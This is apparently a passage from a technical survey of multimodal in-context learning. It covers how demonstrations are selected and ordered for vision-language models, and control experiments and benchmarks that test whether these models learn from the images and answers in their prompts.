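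RICES (Retrieval-based In-Context Example Selection), now the standard baseline, picks the $K$ candidates whose images are most similar to the query image. Adding text similarity helps only if the questions differ. In *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested MMICES, a two-stage method that shortlists 1,024 candidates by image similarity and then re-ranks them by how well each image matches the query's question. Every question in CUB is the same, so re-ranking discards the useful order by image similarity. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMICES reached 34.6% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for RICES.

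Measured benefit is the score most closely tied to good prediction, but computing it requires the correct answer $a$, which is known only for labelled training queries. A second model therefore has to be trained to predict the score for new queries.

Most of these rules judge each candidate alone, so they can fill a prompt with near-duplicates. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Provoking Multi-modal Few-Shot LVLM via Exploration-Exploitation In-Context Learning*, train a network to choose the whole set:

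$$\pi(S \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(d_k \mid d_1, \ldots, d_{k-1}, x).$$

One way to learn which demonstrations to choose is to sample several sets for each training query and give each set a reward of 1 if the vision-language model then answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. Training raises the probability of sets whose reward is above that query's average. *Coreset selection* also considers the set as a whole, but it picks one small subset in advance to represent the pool. One common version minimises the largest distance from any pool example to its nearest chosen example.

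### A worked retrieval

Suppose the colour rule applies. The query is a blue circle, and the pool has five candidates. The similarity scores are invented.

| Candidate | Label | Similarity to query | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large red circle | dax | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| B: small red circle | dax | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| C: off-centre red circle | dax | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| D: red square | dax | 0.84 | 0.85 |
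| E: blue square | wug | 0.82 | 0.70 |

With four shots, RICES returns A, B, C and D, which are all daxes. A model that copies the nearest label or the most common one wrongly answers "dax". The word "wug" doesn't appear in the prompt. If the instruction listed both names, the Bayesian learner from the earlier calculation would still give "wug" a probability of 0.735. Adding text similarity wouldn't change the selection, since every question is "What is this?"

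The diversity rule with $\lambda = 1$ also starts with A. It then selects E, which scores $0.82 - 0.70 = 0.12$, while D scores $-0.01$ and B and C score lower than D. If D and E have a similarity of 0.86, the rule selects D next and B last. The resulting prompt contains both names and the informative red square, although daxes still outnumber wugs by three to one.

Balancing the labels doesn't guarantee an informative prompt either. A balanced pair contains E and one of the four daxes. In three of the four possible pairs, the dax is a red circle, so the pair fits the shape rule as well as the colour rule. The best pair is D and E, which differ only in colour.

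### Which similarity to use

Xiong and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. Many of the nearest neighbours of a magnolia warbler photograph were myrtle warblers, and the model answered "Myrtle Warbler".

Li and colleagues measured how often an OpenFlamingo model's answer also appeared among its 16 demonstrations on VQAv2. The rate was 37% with random demonstrations, 54% with similar images and 80% with similar questions. Part of that rise is harmless, because similar questions often have the same correct answer. But similar questions also gave the lowest accuracy, averaging 48.8% over four and eight shots, compared with 49.9% for random demonstrations and 51.7% for similar images. When they included the query itself as a demonstration with a wrong answer, the model repeated that answer 45.7% of the time, almost exactly as often as it repeated a correct one. Baldassini and colleagues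 (2024) likewise found that with retrieved demonstrations, in-context learning did no better than a majority vote over the demonstrations' answers.

Xu and colleagues found more use for text. Across their tasks, demonstrations with similar text usually beat random ones. Image similarity helped most in extracting named fields from pictures of documents, where the content of the picture matters more. Two of their eight-shot tests show the contrast:

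| Task and model | Random | Similar images | Similar text (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining unanswerable questions, Idefics2-8B | 37.4% | 38.8% | 63.2% |
| Declining unanswerable questions, GPT-4o | 33.4% | 40.0% | 46.6% |
| Counting letters in a pictured word, OpenFlamingo-9B | 60.4% | 57.4% | 38.2% |
| Counting letters in a pictured word, GPT-4o | 91.4% | 90.6% | 85.8% |

In the counting task, the question only names a letter, while the answer depends on the word in the picture. Demonstrations with similarly worded questions therefore contain numbers that the model may copy even though they are unrelated to the query. These are old models, but it is a reasonable rule of thumb to retrieve demonstrations by the part of the input that determines the answer.

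### Three methods from 2026

Allabadi and colleagues train GRIP's retriever to favour demonstrations that help the vision-language model. They take a labelled query and its 16 nearest neighbours, and run the model with each neighbour as the only demonstration. In classification and question answering, a neighbour counts as helpful if the model answers correctly. They then fine-tune a CLIP image encoder to move helpful neighbours closer to the query and the others further away. After this training, new queries need only an ordinary nearest-neighbour search.

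The helpful neighbours had an average rank of about 8 out of 16, close to the 8.5 expected by chance. The researchers conclude that similarity is a poor guide to usefulness. However, all 16 candidates were already close matches, which weakens the evidence. Also, if a query is so easy that the model answers it correctly with every neighbour, all 16 count as helpful and their average rank is automatically 8.5.

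The accuracy results are better evidence. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRIP beat three image-similarity baselines on all six datasets. On pet breeds it reached 83.9%, compared with 79.0% for the best baseline and 75.9% with no demonstration. With Idefics2-8B, it was best on only three of the six datasets. Retrievers trained on these open models also improved GPT-4o's accuracy slightly on science questions, with a best score of 85.9% compared with 84.8% for plain CLIP. But on aerial photographs, Idefics2 scored 80.0% with a retriever trained for Qwen, compared with 85.9% with plain CLIP. All of these prompts had a single demonstration, so the study does not show how well the chosen examples work together.

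**Counterfactual examples.** Xiong and colleagues look for pictures that resemble the query but differ in one important attribute. Their method, CIRCLES, asks the vision-language model for the decisive attributes of the query image, then for a caption $c$ that describes the image with one attribute changed, such as a plain belly in place of a striped one. Candidates are scored by

$$z(c) \cdot z(v_i) + z(q) \cdot z(q_i).$$

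Half of the 32 demonstrations come from this search and half from RICES.

**Mined errors.** Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, have the model answer every example in the pool and keep those it gets wrong, along with its mistaken answers $\hat y_i$. For a new query, the model makes a first guess $\hat y$. Their method, SMILE, then retrieves past errors by

$$z(\hat y) \cdot z(\hat y_i)$$

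and puts them after some ordinary image neighbours. If the model's guess is "fox sparrow", the prompt will include birds that it previously mistook for fox sparrows, with their correct names.

| Demonstrations | Gemma3-4B, CUB | Gemma3-4B, OK-VQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CUB | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 19.1% | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Random | 10.0% | 24.8% | 26.3% | 41.7% |
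| RICES | 65.4% | 26.7% | 82.2% | 43.7% |
| CIRCLES | 72.0% | 31.3% | 82.2% | 43.5% |
| SMILE | 72.2% | 35.0% | 82.6% | 47.8% |

The counterfactual pictures in CIRCLES may contribute little. On birds, ordinary image retrieval provides nearly all of the gain. CIRCLES added 6.6 points for the small Gemma model, but adding the attributes to a RICES prompt as text, without counterfactual pictures, worked just as well (72.0%). On OK-VQA, most of the improvement seems to come from matching the questions. Without the question term in its score, CIRCLES reached only 27.7% with Gemma3-4B, and with Qwen2.5-VL-7B it fell to 40.8%, below RICES.

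The case for mined errors is stronger on open-ended questions. With Qwen on OK-VQA, image neighbours alone gave 43.2%, adding random past errors gave 42.9%, and adding errors matched to the first guess gave 47.8%. On CUB, the three figures were 81.2%, 81.2% and 82.6%. The comparison with CIRCLES is less reliable because Zhao and Yu copied the other methods' scores from Xiong and colleagues but wrote their own prompts, which list the class names for classification. On VizWiz, they also replace the model's answer with "unanswerable" whenever at least half of the demonstrations have that label. Part of their gain there, from 77.6% to 83.4% with Qwen, comes from this rule.

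Pictures that the model had classified correctly can be better demonstrations than those it had misclassified. For bird species with at least four pictures of each kind, retrieving only from the correctly classified pictures gave 92.4% accuracy, while retrieving only from the misclassified ones gave 83.3%. The misclassified pictures matter mainly because the model had misclassified every labelled picture of 77 species, so without them the pool has no examples of those species.

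### Retrieval or learning

A simple check on any retrieval gain is to take the vision-language model out and let the demonstrations vote:

$$\hat y_{\text{vote}} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i \in S} s_i \, \mathbb{1}[a_i = y].$$

Here $s_i$ is a candidate's similarity to the query, and the indicator is 1 when its label is $y$. This is the prediction rule of Matching Networks, with similarities from a ready-made encoder as the weights. The three 2026 papers do not include this rule in their main comparisons.

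There are signs that a vote among the demonstrations' labels would do well on birds. When Zhao and Yu changed only the encoder used for retrieval, accuracy on CUB ranged from 70.9% with the smallest CLIP model to 83.9% with a much larger one, a 13-point difference due to the quality of the search. On the 77 species mentioned above, accuracy was 76.3% with the full pool and 11.7% when the pool contained none of their pictures. The demonstrations clearly supplied names that the model would not otherwise have given, but a vote could have supplied them too.

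If the model does no better than the vote, retrieval is enough to explain the gain. Any accuracy beyond the vote comes from the model, but it could reflect knowledge from pretraining. Thirty-two neighbours might narrow 200 species to five, and the model might then recognise the right one without learning anything from the pictures. Correct answers on queries where the vote is wrong would be better evidence of learning, especially with arbitrary labels.

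The same caution applies when demonstrations contradict what a model knows. Xu and colleagues swapped "yes" and "no" in the demonstrations' answers. The smaller models followed the swapped answers only when the demonstrations' text was similar to the query's, and their accuracy against the true answers then fell well below 50%. They may have learned the reversed rule, but copying the answer to the most similar question could have produced the same result.

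### Order

Once the demonstrations are selected, the usual convention is to put the most similar one last, next to the query. Xu and colleagues follow this convention. It suits models that give more weight to later demonstrations, but it also makes copying more likely when the last demonstration has the wrong label.

Li and colleagues found that OpenFlamingo consistently did better when they retrieved demonstrations by picture similarity and then ordered them by question similarity, or the reverse. Other reorderings that help text models did not help OpenFlamingo.

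SMILE places the mined errors last, but their position probably doesn't explain their benefit on OK-VQA, because random errors in the same position did not help. SMILE and CIRCLES both show the query twice, before and after the demonstrations. The first copy lets the model process the demonstrations with the query already in context.

For a fixed support set, a practical approach is to compare a few orders on labelled examples outside the test set, avoiding orders that end with a run of one label. If the remaining differences matter, one can average over several orders.

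### When the pool comes from another source

A factory may have labelled photographs from an old camera but only unlabelled ones from its new camera, and must choose between using the old photographs as demonstrations and having the model label the new ones. Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of choice with OpenFlamingo on five question-answering datasets, and found that suitable pictures and questions improved accuracy more than correct labels did. Average accuracy was 13.5% with no demonstrations, 25.5% with correctly labelled demonstrations from another dataset, and 34.4% with examples from the query's own dataset that the model had labelled itself. Using the best outside source for each dataset gave an average of only 30.9%.

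Similarity search can worsen the effects of a mismatch between the demonstration pool and the queries. To measure how much the model relied on the query image, the researchers replaced it with a black one and computed the KL divergence between the two answer distributions. The divergence was consistently lower with retrieved demonstrations than with random ones, indicating that the model relied less on the image. Accuracy held up when the pool matched the queries, presumably because the patterns in the text were still useful, but fell substantially under some shifts, such as from counting questions to the poor-quality photographs of VizWiz. *Mimicking or Reasoning* similarly found that models tended to copy from the demonstrations when these came from another dataset.

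Their remedy, PACE, combines both kinds of example in one pool. Let $a^*$ be the model's preferred first answer token with candidate $e$ in the prompt. The candidate's score is

$$\log p_\theta(a^* \mid e, v, q) - \max\big[\log p_\theta(a^* \mid e, v_{\text{black}}, q),\; \log p_\theta(a^* \mid e_0, v, q)\big],$$

where $e_0$ is a typical example from the labelled source. Suppose one candidate gives $a^*$ a probability of 0.60, which drops to 0.50 with a black image and 0.30 with the typical example. Its score is $\log_2(0.60/0.50) = 0.26$ bits. Another gives 0.50, with 0.10 and 0.30 for the same two comparisons, and scores 0.74 bits. PACE prefers the second, because the first candidate's answer barely depends on the query image. The correct answer does not enter the score, so a candidate that supports an image-based mistake can also score well.

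If too few candidates have positive scores, PACE adds earlier queries whose answers were confident and consistent (74% of those answers were correct), or labelled source examples. Across all 25 combinations of source and query dataset, it averaged 32.6% at four shots, against 30.6% for RICES. The gains were larger for some severe mismatches. With VizWiz as the source and pathology images as the queries, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 19.8%. That is still too low to be useful, and OpenFlamingo is a 2023 model. PACE's overall average is also below the 34.4% for self-labelled examples alone. The two figures come from different set-ups, but the simpler method is also worth trying when there are plenty of unlabelled target images.

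### A decision procedure

1. If one support set must serve every query, choose it by hand. Include every label and at least one pair of examples that rules out the most likely wrong rule.
2. If the pool is large and matches the queries, start with RICES. Add question similarity when the questions vary, and compare both with random draws.
3. Inspect the retrieved labels. If they are all the same, replace the weakest match with the nearest example that has a different label.
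4. Compute the similarity-weighted vote on the same support sets. If it matches the model's accuracy, use the vote, which is cheaper.
5. If open-ended questions still produce repeated mistakes, try mined errors. Train a retriever on measured benefit only if there are enough labelled queries, and test it on the model that will use it.
6. If the pool comes from another source, label some target examples by hand. Where that is impossible, compare the model's own labels on target images with the mismatched pool, using a small checked sample.

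## Testing reliance by altering the demonstrations

Demonstrations can raise accuracy even if the model uses only part of them. The gain may come from the pictures, the answers or just the wording. To find out which, an experimenter can change one part of the demonstrations, keep the query the same and run the model again. The prediction should change if it depends on that part.

For a query with correct answer $y$ and an altered support set $S'$, the effect is

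$$\Delta = \log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x, S) - \log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x, S').$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the original version helped. Averaged over many queries, $\Delta$ is the rise in log loss caused by the alteration. Most studies report only accuracy, which can stay the same while the model gets different questions right, so counting changed answers is also useful. Reordering the same demonstrations gives a baseline, because order alone changes predictions.

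### The controls and what they should do

The table shows the usual controls for the two-shot prompt, in which a red square is named dax, a blue square is named wug, and the query is the blue circle. The last column gives the predictions of the Bayesian learner from the earlier calculation, which gives the shape rule a prior probability of 0.7 and allows for 10% slips.

| Change to the prompt | What the learner has left | $p(\text{wug})$ |
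|---|---|---|
| None | Evidence for the colour rule | 0.735 |
| Remove or blank the demonstration images | Two names and the query | 0.340 |
| Exchange the two answers | Evidence for the shape rule | 0.136 |
| Keep only the text, with no query image either | Two names | 0.500 |
| Use demonstrations from an unrelated task | The query | 0.340 |

A model that gave 0.735 in every row would not be using these demonstrations at all. Real results are rarely this clear, because most controls change more than one thing.

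Deleting the images from the demonstrations tests whether the model relies on them, but it also shortens the prompt and breaks the alternation of image and text that the model saw in training. A drop in accuracy may come from this unfamiliar format rather than from the missing images. Blank images keep the layout but remove the content. Random images from the candidate pool keep the layout and look natural, but they pair each answer with the wrong image, so they both withhold information and mislead the model.

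Shuffling the answers within the support set changes only which answer is paired with which picture. The label words, their frequencies and the format stay the same. With four demonstrations and two labels used twice each, a random shuffle gives each picture its correct label half the time. A model that learns from the pairing should then assign the two labels similar probabilities, and its answers should reverse only if the two labels are swapped on every demonstration.

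**Keeping only the text.** If the model still beats the most common answer with every image gone, the wording gives something away.

An experimenter can replace the demonstrations with ones from another dataset that show the same kind of task but with different pictures, topics and answer styles. If accuracy drops, any of these differences could be the reason, so the experimenter has to check the outputs for format errors before drawing conclusions about learning.

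### Early evidence that text mattered most

Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) ran several of these controls in *Understanding and Improving In-Context Learning on Vision-language Models*. They tested OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, two open copies of Flamingo, on three question-answering datasets (VQAv2, OK-VQA and GQA) and the captioning dataset MSCOCO. In their main results, deleting the demonstration images or turning them white left most scores nearly unchanged. Deleting the query image cut question-answering scores by up to half and captioning scores by nearly 100%, so the models were using the query image.

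Changes to the text had varied effects. When the researchers replaced an answer with one from the same question about a different picture, scores barely moved. Replacing the questions with random ones lowered scores considerably, and replacing the answers with random English words brought them close to zero. The near-zero scores are easy to misread, because a model that replies with a random word after seeing several random words has followed its demonstrations, even though the benchmark counts that word as wrong.

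Chen and colleagues also removed the images after RICES had used them to pick the demonstrations, and scores again hardly changed. Images similar to the query image tend to come with relevant questions and captions, so searching by image can help even a model that ignores the retrieved images.

Chen and colleagues attributed the small effect of removing demonstration images to Flamingo's attention mask, which gives the query's text direct access only to the query image. Blocking the demonstration images left the model's final internal vectors about 90% similar to the originals. But the mask can't be the whole explanation, because IDEFICS has the same design and removing the images hurt it much more. In their results with four demonstrations, the 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS scored 96.45 on captioning with the images and 67.77 without them, while OpenFlamingo's score barely changed.

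*MIBench* (2024) found the same split on closed-ended visual questions. Removing the images made no significant difference to OpenFlamingo but clearly hurt IDEFICS and a third model, MMICL. The training data may explain this. According to an appendix to *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024), OpenFlamingo learned from web pages with shorter texts and many duplicate pictures, whereas the IDEFICS data had less duplication and more detailed text. No one retrained the two models on each other's data, so this remains a guess. Either way, Chen and colleagues' main result applies to OpenFlamingo on these tasks, not to every vision-language model.

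### Text dominance depends on the task

The main experiments in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, by Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, tested the 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS on captioning, classification and question answering. They used up to 5,000 queries per dataset, and each experiment was run three times. The effects below are for 16 randomly chosen demonstrations.

| Task | Change | Effect |
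|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Remove or randomise the images | Typically 1.2 to 1.5 points lower |
| Question answering | Remove the questions | 3.5 points lower |
| Question answering | Use random questions | 9.5 points lower |
| Classification | Remove the images | Only 0.47 points above no demonstrations |
| Captioning | Remove the images | 31 points above no demonstrations, but 20 below the full prompt |

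The researchers conclude that text mainly drives in-context learning in these models. That fits the question-answering results, but in classification nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the images were removed. A list of class names gives little indication of which name belongs to the query. Captions were useful alone because they show the expected length, style and vocabulary. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the relative importance of images and text varied between tasks.

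When the demonstration images were replaced with random ones, the model's captions got worse as the number of mismatched demonstrations grew, and it increasingly used the most common phrases from the demonstration captions. A model that ignored the images would not have reacted to the mismatch this way.

When Baldassini and colleagues switched from random demonstrations to RICES, which selects demonstrations whose images resemble the query's, removing or randomising the images no longer hurt performance much, but randomising the answers hurt it a lot. The image search had already chosen answers related to the query. In any later study that retrieves demonstrations by image similarity, the text will likewise carry information from the images even after they are removed.

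### Majority voting and copying

Baldassini and colleagues compared IDEFICS, given demonstrations retrieved by RICES, with a similarity-weighted vote over the demonstrations' labels. In classification, the vote did about as well as the model. Balancing the labels in the prompt made both less accurate, which suggests that the model was relying on label frequencies. The researchers call in-context learning with RICES useless for classification. That is a fair practical judgement for this model and these datasets, since the vote takes much less computation, but similar accuracy doesn't prove that the model was computing a vote.

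On captioning and open-ended questions, voting did worse than the model did with random demonstrations. The evidence of reliance on these tasks is that the model sometimes copied answers from the demonstrations. With RICES, the output exactly matched the last demonstration's answer in 12% of question-answering cases, excluding yes/no answers, regardless of the number of demonstrations. In captioning, the rate fell from 24% with four demonstrations to 4% with 32. Exact copies were extremely rare with random demonstrations. When the researchers reversed the order, putting the least similar example last, the model copied the last answer less often but still favoured recent answers over those from the most similar examples.

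These rates don't distinguish copying a mistake from arriving at the same correct answer, because RICES puts the most similar demonstration last, and that demonstration's answer is often right for the query too. Li and colleagues' test with a planted wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying.

### Seven captioning models and their attention

dos Santos and colleagues tried both blacked-out and deleted images on seven models, with MS COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps as the captioning benchmarks. Comparing the two controls separates the picture's content from its place in the format:

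| Model | Images blacked out | Images deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Idefics2, before instruction tuning | Little change | Sharp drop, mainly with few shots |
| Idefics2, after instruction tuning | Little change | Much less harm than before tuning |
| OpenFlamingo | Little change | Little change |
| LLaVA v1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | Little change | Better |
| InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 | Better on two benchmarks | Better |
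| InstructBLIP with Vicuna | Better on two benchmarks | Sharp drop, mainly with few shots |

Deleting the demonstration images would, on its own, have suggested that the untuned Idefics2 relied on what they showed. Replacing them with black images showed that the model mostly needed some image in each position. The likely reason, according to the researchers, is that captions without images look nothing like the pages of interleaved text and images in its training data.

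They conclude that these models do not "see" the images in the context, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. They retrieved only demonstrations whose pictures were similar to the query, so the captions already described similar scenes, and blacking out the pictures tested only whether they added anything to those captions. IDEFICS, the predecessor of Idefics2, used images when its demonstrations were random but seemed not to use them when the demonstrations were retrieved. Repeating the experiment with random demonstrations would show whether the same is true of these seven models.

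The study also measured attention in five of the models, using five demonstrations. Idefics2 and the LLaVA models gave the most weight to the opening words of the prompt, and much of the rest to the query image, the instruction and the words already generated. Within the demonstrations, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gave much more weight to the captions than to the images, while InstructBLIP with Vicuna concentrated on the images and ignored the captions.

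This last model shows why attention weights are poor evidence that a model uses what it attends to. It attended strongly to the demonstration images, yet did as well or better when they were replaced with black images. Across the models, the attention maps were also much the same for black images as for real ones. An attention head passes on a weighted sum, $\sum_t \alpha_t u_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the weight on position $t$ and $u_t$ is the vector from that position. If $u_t$ barely depends on what the picture shows, position $t$ contributes nothing useful about the picture, even when $\alpha_t$ is large.

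A model may use a demonstration's image even when its answer attends to the caption instead. The caption's tokens come after the image and can take in visual information in the early layers, so some of what the answer receives from them may have come from the image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* makes the general point that a shift in attention does not establish a cause, and also blocks selected image tokens to see whether the answers change.

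### Demonstrations from another dataset

*Mimicking or Reasoning* has the broadest set of controls. Its researchers first asked whether a model that had learned how to answer visual questions would benefit from demonstrations taken from a different question-answering dataset. They paired TextVQA, where the answer usually requires reading text in the picture, with OK-VQA. OpenFlamingo improved steadily as they added demonstrations from the query's own dataset, and hardly at all with demonstrations from the other one. Two newer models gave these accuracies with 16 demonstrations:

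| Model and queries | Source of demonstrations | None | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2-8B, TextVQA | TextVQA | 64.6% | 67.5% | 65.9% |
| Idefics2-8B, TextVQA | OK-VQA | 64.6% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Idefics2-8B, OK-VQA | OK-VQA | 56.5% | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| Idefics2-8B, OK-VQA | TextVQA | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | TextVQA | 79.1% | 78.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | OK-VQA | 79.1% | 77.4% | 75.5% |
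| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, OK-VQA | OK-VQA | 54.1% | 54.9% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, OK-VQA | TextVQA | 54.1% | 53.3% | 48.5% |

With random demonstrations, the source made little difference to Qwen's accuracy, which the researchers attribute to its better control of answer format. With retrieved demonstrations, the source changed its accuracy on OK-VQA by ten points, so Qwen was clearly sensitive to them. It may have copied their answers or imitated them in reading text off the picture, but we can't tell which from the accuracies alone. Idefics2 did slightly better on TextVQA with demonstrations from OK-VQA, which is hard to explain if matching the source is what helps.

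Format accounts for some of the largest gains. Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 53.9% to 74.5% with one demonstration, then stayed within a point of that with up to eight. Both question-answering datasets score answers by string matching. On three reasoning benchmarks where a model judged the answers, the same model's best few-shot result was at most 1.3 points above its result with no demonstrations. The tasks differ as well as the scoring, but a jump after one example followed by a plateau is what one would expect if the model only needed to see the answer format.

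### Adding written reasoning

A short answer may not contain enough information about how to solve a problem, so the same researchers added reasoning to each demonstration. They had the model write out its steps for every example in the support set, then used the steps and answer together as a demonstration. They did this mainly for models trained to reason before answering, because these models' usual output differs in form from demonstrations that contain only answers.

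Matching the form of the demonstrations to the form of the model's own responses usually helped. On M³CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images, LLaVA-CoT scored 56.3% with no demonstrations, 42.3% with eight that contained only answers, and 51.0% with eight that also contained reasoning. For this model, adding reasoning mostly undid damage caused by the mismatch in form.

Other results on M³CoT show how much the models varied:

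| Model | Demonstrations contain | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Answers | 51.8% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Answers | 70.2% | 68.9% | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| VL-Rethinker-72B | Reasoning and answers | 74.9% | 76.2% | 76.3% | 76.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | Reasoning and answers | 73.5% | 69.0% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Reasoning and answers | 71.4% | 73.6% | 73.8% | 74.7% |

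The study tests 14 combinations of model and prompting method on three reasoning benchmarks, which makes 42 comparisons. The best few-shot result beat the result with no demonstrations in only 15 of them, and the largest gain was 3.3 points, for Gemini. Because each few-shot result is the best of four shot counts, the true benefit is probably smaller. On OK-VQA, demonstrations improved results in 10 of 12 comparisons, though some of those gains will be improvements in answer format.

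Improving the reasoning in the demonstrations made little difference to accuracy. The researchers removed examples whose generated answers were wrong, supplied correct reasoning from the datasets, or did both. On VL-Rethinker-7B, no change moved accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The clearest exception was InternVL2.5-4B-MPO, which gained 7.3 points on M³CoT with two demonstrations when the researchers removed those with wrong answers, but it was still less accurate than with no demonstrations.

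Retrieval helped the ordinary Llama model on M³CoT, ScienceQA and OK-VQA, but LLaVA-CoT, a version of Llama trained to reason, consistently did better with random demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because two questions that look alike may need quite different reasoning.

### When no change is the right response

*Mimicking or Reasoning* concludes from these results that current models lack a true ability to learn from multimodal demonstrations. The models' insensitivity to changes in the demonstrations supports this conclusion only if a better predictor would have changed its answers.

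The paper's own classification of tasks shows why that premise can fail. Some tasks are well defined without demonstrations, such as ordinary visual question answering. Others are not, such as naming objects with made-up words. All five datasets in its experiments are of the first kind. If the query already determines the task $\tau$, then for an ideal predictor

$$p(y \mid x, S) = p(y \mid x, \tau) = p(y \mid x, S')$$

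for any two support sets. A model asked "What colour is this?" about a blue circle should say "blue" whichever demonstrations came before.

Even demonstrations with wrong answers may barely change a learner's prediction. Suppose a learner gives ordinary colour naming a prior probability of 0.999 and a scheme with "red" and "blue" reversed 0.001, again with 10% slips. For a blue query, its probability of answering "blue" is 0.899 with no demonstrations, 0.840 after two with reversed names, and 0.206 after four. An experimenter who stopped at two would find only a small effect, although the learner uses every demonstration correctly.

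Some of the models had also been trained on the benchmarks. The InternVL2.5 training data included ScienceQA, A-OKVQA, OK-VQA and TextVQA. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 98.1% on ScienceQA with no demonstrations, so demonstrations could have raised its score by at most 1.9 points.

M³CoT leaves much more room for improvement, but many of its errors may come from misreading the image or lacking a fact, and a worked solution to another question would not supply either. The small effects of rationale quality are therefore weak evidence about whether models learn from demonstrations. The drops in accuracy do show that these models used demonstrations badly, whatever they could have learned from them. A good predictor would not lose ten points after reading eight relevant examples, as InternVL2.5-8B-MPO did, or answer OK-VQA questions less accurately because the retrieved examples came from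 TextVQA.

### The same controls where demonstrations are needed

Running the controls on tasks that cannot be answered from the query alone removes the ambiguity. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B on five tasks from TrueMICL, a benchmark whose answers depend on the demonstrations. They replaced the usual task descriptions with one generic instruction, so the wording did not reveal the rule.

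| Demonstrations | 2 shots | 4 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Answers shuffled | 38.2% | 35.7% |
| Images shuffled | 37.7% | 36.1% |
| Taken from a task with a different rule | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| None | 32.2% | 32.4% |

Four correct demonstrations added 34 points, and shuffling either the images or the answers removed about nine-tenths of that gain. The loss is hard to explain by format or label frequency, because shuffling changes neither. The model scored lower with demonstrations of a different rule than with none, as expected if it follows its demonstrations. The claim that vision-language models don't use the images in their demonstrations is therefore false for this model on these tasks.

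The model still depends heavily on verbal hints. On two of the tasks, Shabtay and colleagues measured 78.3% accuracy when the instruction described the task and 44.8% when it did not. The model reached 99.8% both when it received the demonstrations as text and when it first transcribed the images itself. It could therefore read the pictures and work out the rule from words, but it often failed to infer the rule directly from the pictures.

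## Testing learning where the query or the training prior is not enough

Ordinary visual questions are a poor test of learning from demonstrations. Researchers can instead ask questions that have no determinate answer without the demonstrations, as TrueMICL does. They can also show pictures that contradict the training prior, such as a peacock with three legs, so that a model relying on that prior makes a predictable mistake.

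### One operator-induction item

*VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) introduced a task called *operator induction*. Each picture shows two digits with a question mark between them. The question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the answer is the result. If the query is "2 ? 7", the answer could be 9, −5 or 14. With no demonstrations and no reason to favour one operation, the best prediction gives each of these a probability of one third.

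Some demonstrations settle the matter and others don't:

| Demonstration | If adding | If subtracting | If multiplying | Operations still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ? 3 = 4 | 4 | −2 | 3 | Addition |
| 2 ? 2 = 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Addition, multiplication |
| 5 ? 0 = 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Addition, subtraction |
| 0 ? 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |

After "2 ? 2 = 4", the query's answer is 9 or 14 with equal probability, and repeating the same demonstration ten times would not change that. A second demonstration, "5 ? 0 = 5", leaves addition as the only possible operation, so the answer is 9. For 89 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, one demonstration is enough to identify the operation, whichever it is. The exceptions are 2 ? 2 and the ten pairs that end in zero.

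The model has to read the demonstration pictures, because the answer "4" alone reveals very little. Some answers do identify the operation, since with single digits only subtraction can give a negative number and only multiplication can give a number above 18. Demonstrations without their pictures should therefore still produce a small gain.

The VL-ICL test set uses each of 20 pairs of digits with all three operations, so a model that always adds will be right about a third of the time. Three of the stronger models scored between 33% and 37% with no demonstrations. Such a score does not show whether a model can infer an operation.

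The instruction in the main experiments also named the three possible operations. The model already had all three skills and only needed the demonstrations to work out which one to use, so the task is near the blurred boundary between task recognition and task learning.

### VL-ICL Bench and made-up names

Zong and colleagues built VL-ICL Bench after finding that, on existing captioning and question-answering tests, nearly all of the gain from demonstrations disappeared when a model judged the answers by meaning. The benchmark has ten tasks, six with text answers and four in which the model generates a picture. They write the goal as $p_\theta(y \mid x, I, S)$, where $y$ is the answer, $x$ is the query, $I$ is the instruction and $S$ is the support set of demonstrations. Separating $I$ from $S$ is useful because a detailed instruction can reveal the rule that the demonstrations should teach.

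One of the tasks continues the experiment with made-up names that Tsimpoukelli and colleagues ran on *Frozen*. The support set shows two kinds of object under names such as "dax" and "perpo", and the model has to name a new picture. Zero-shot accuracy is zero, since no model would produce these names unprompted. But a model that learns only the two names and guesses between them will score 50%, so the scores in the first column below are weaker evidence of learning than they seem. These scores are each model's best result at any number of shots.

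| Model | Made-up names | Operator induction, zero-shot and best | Same, with each digit in its own picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 58.0% | 15.0%, 25.0% | 16.7%, 16.7% |
| IDEFICS-80B | 62.5% | 13.3%, 21.7% | 25.0%, 36.7% |
| GPT-4V | 78.0% | 24.0%, 92.0% | 36.0%, 74.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 98.7% | 33.3%, 75.6% | 38.3%, 47.8% |

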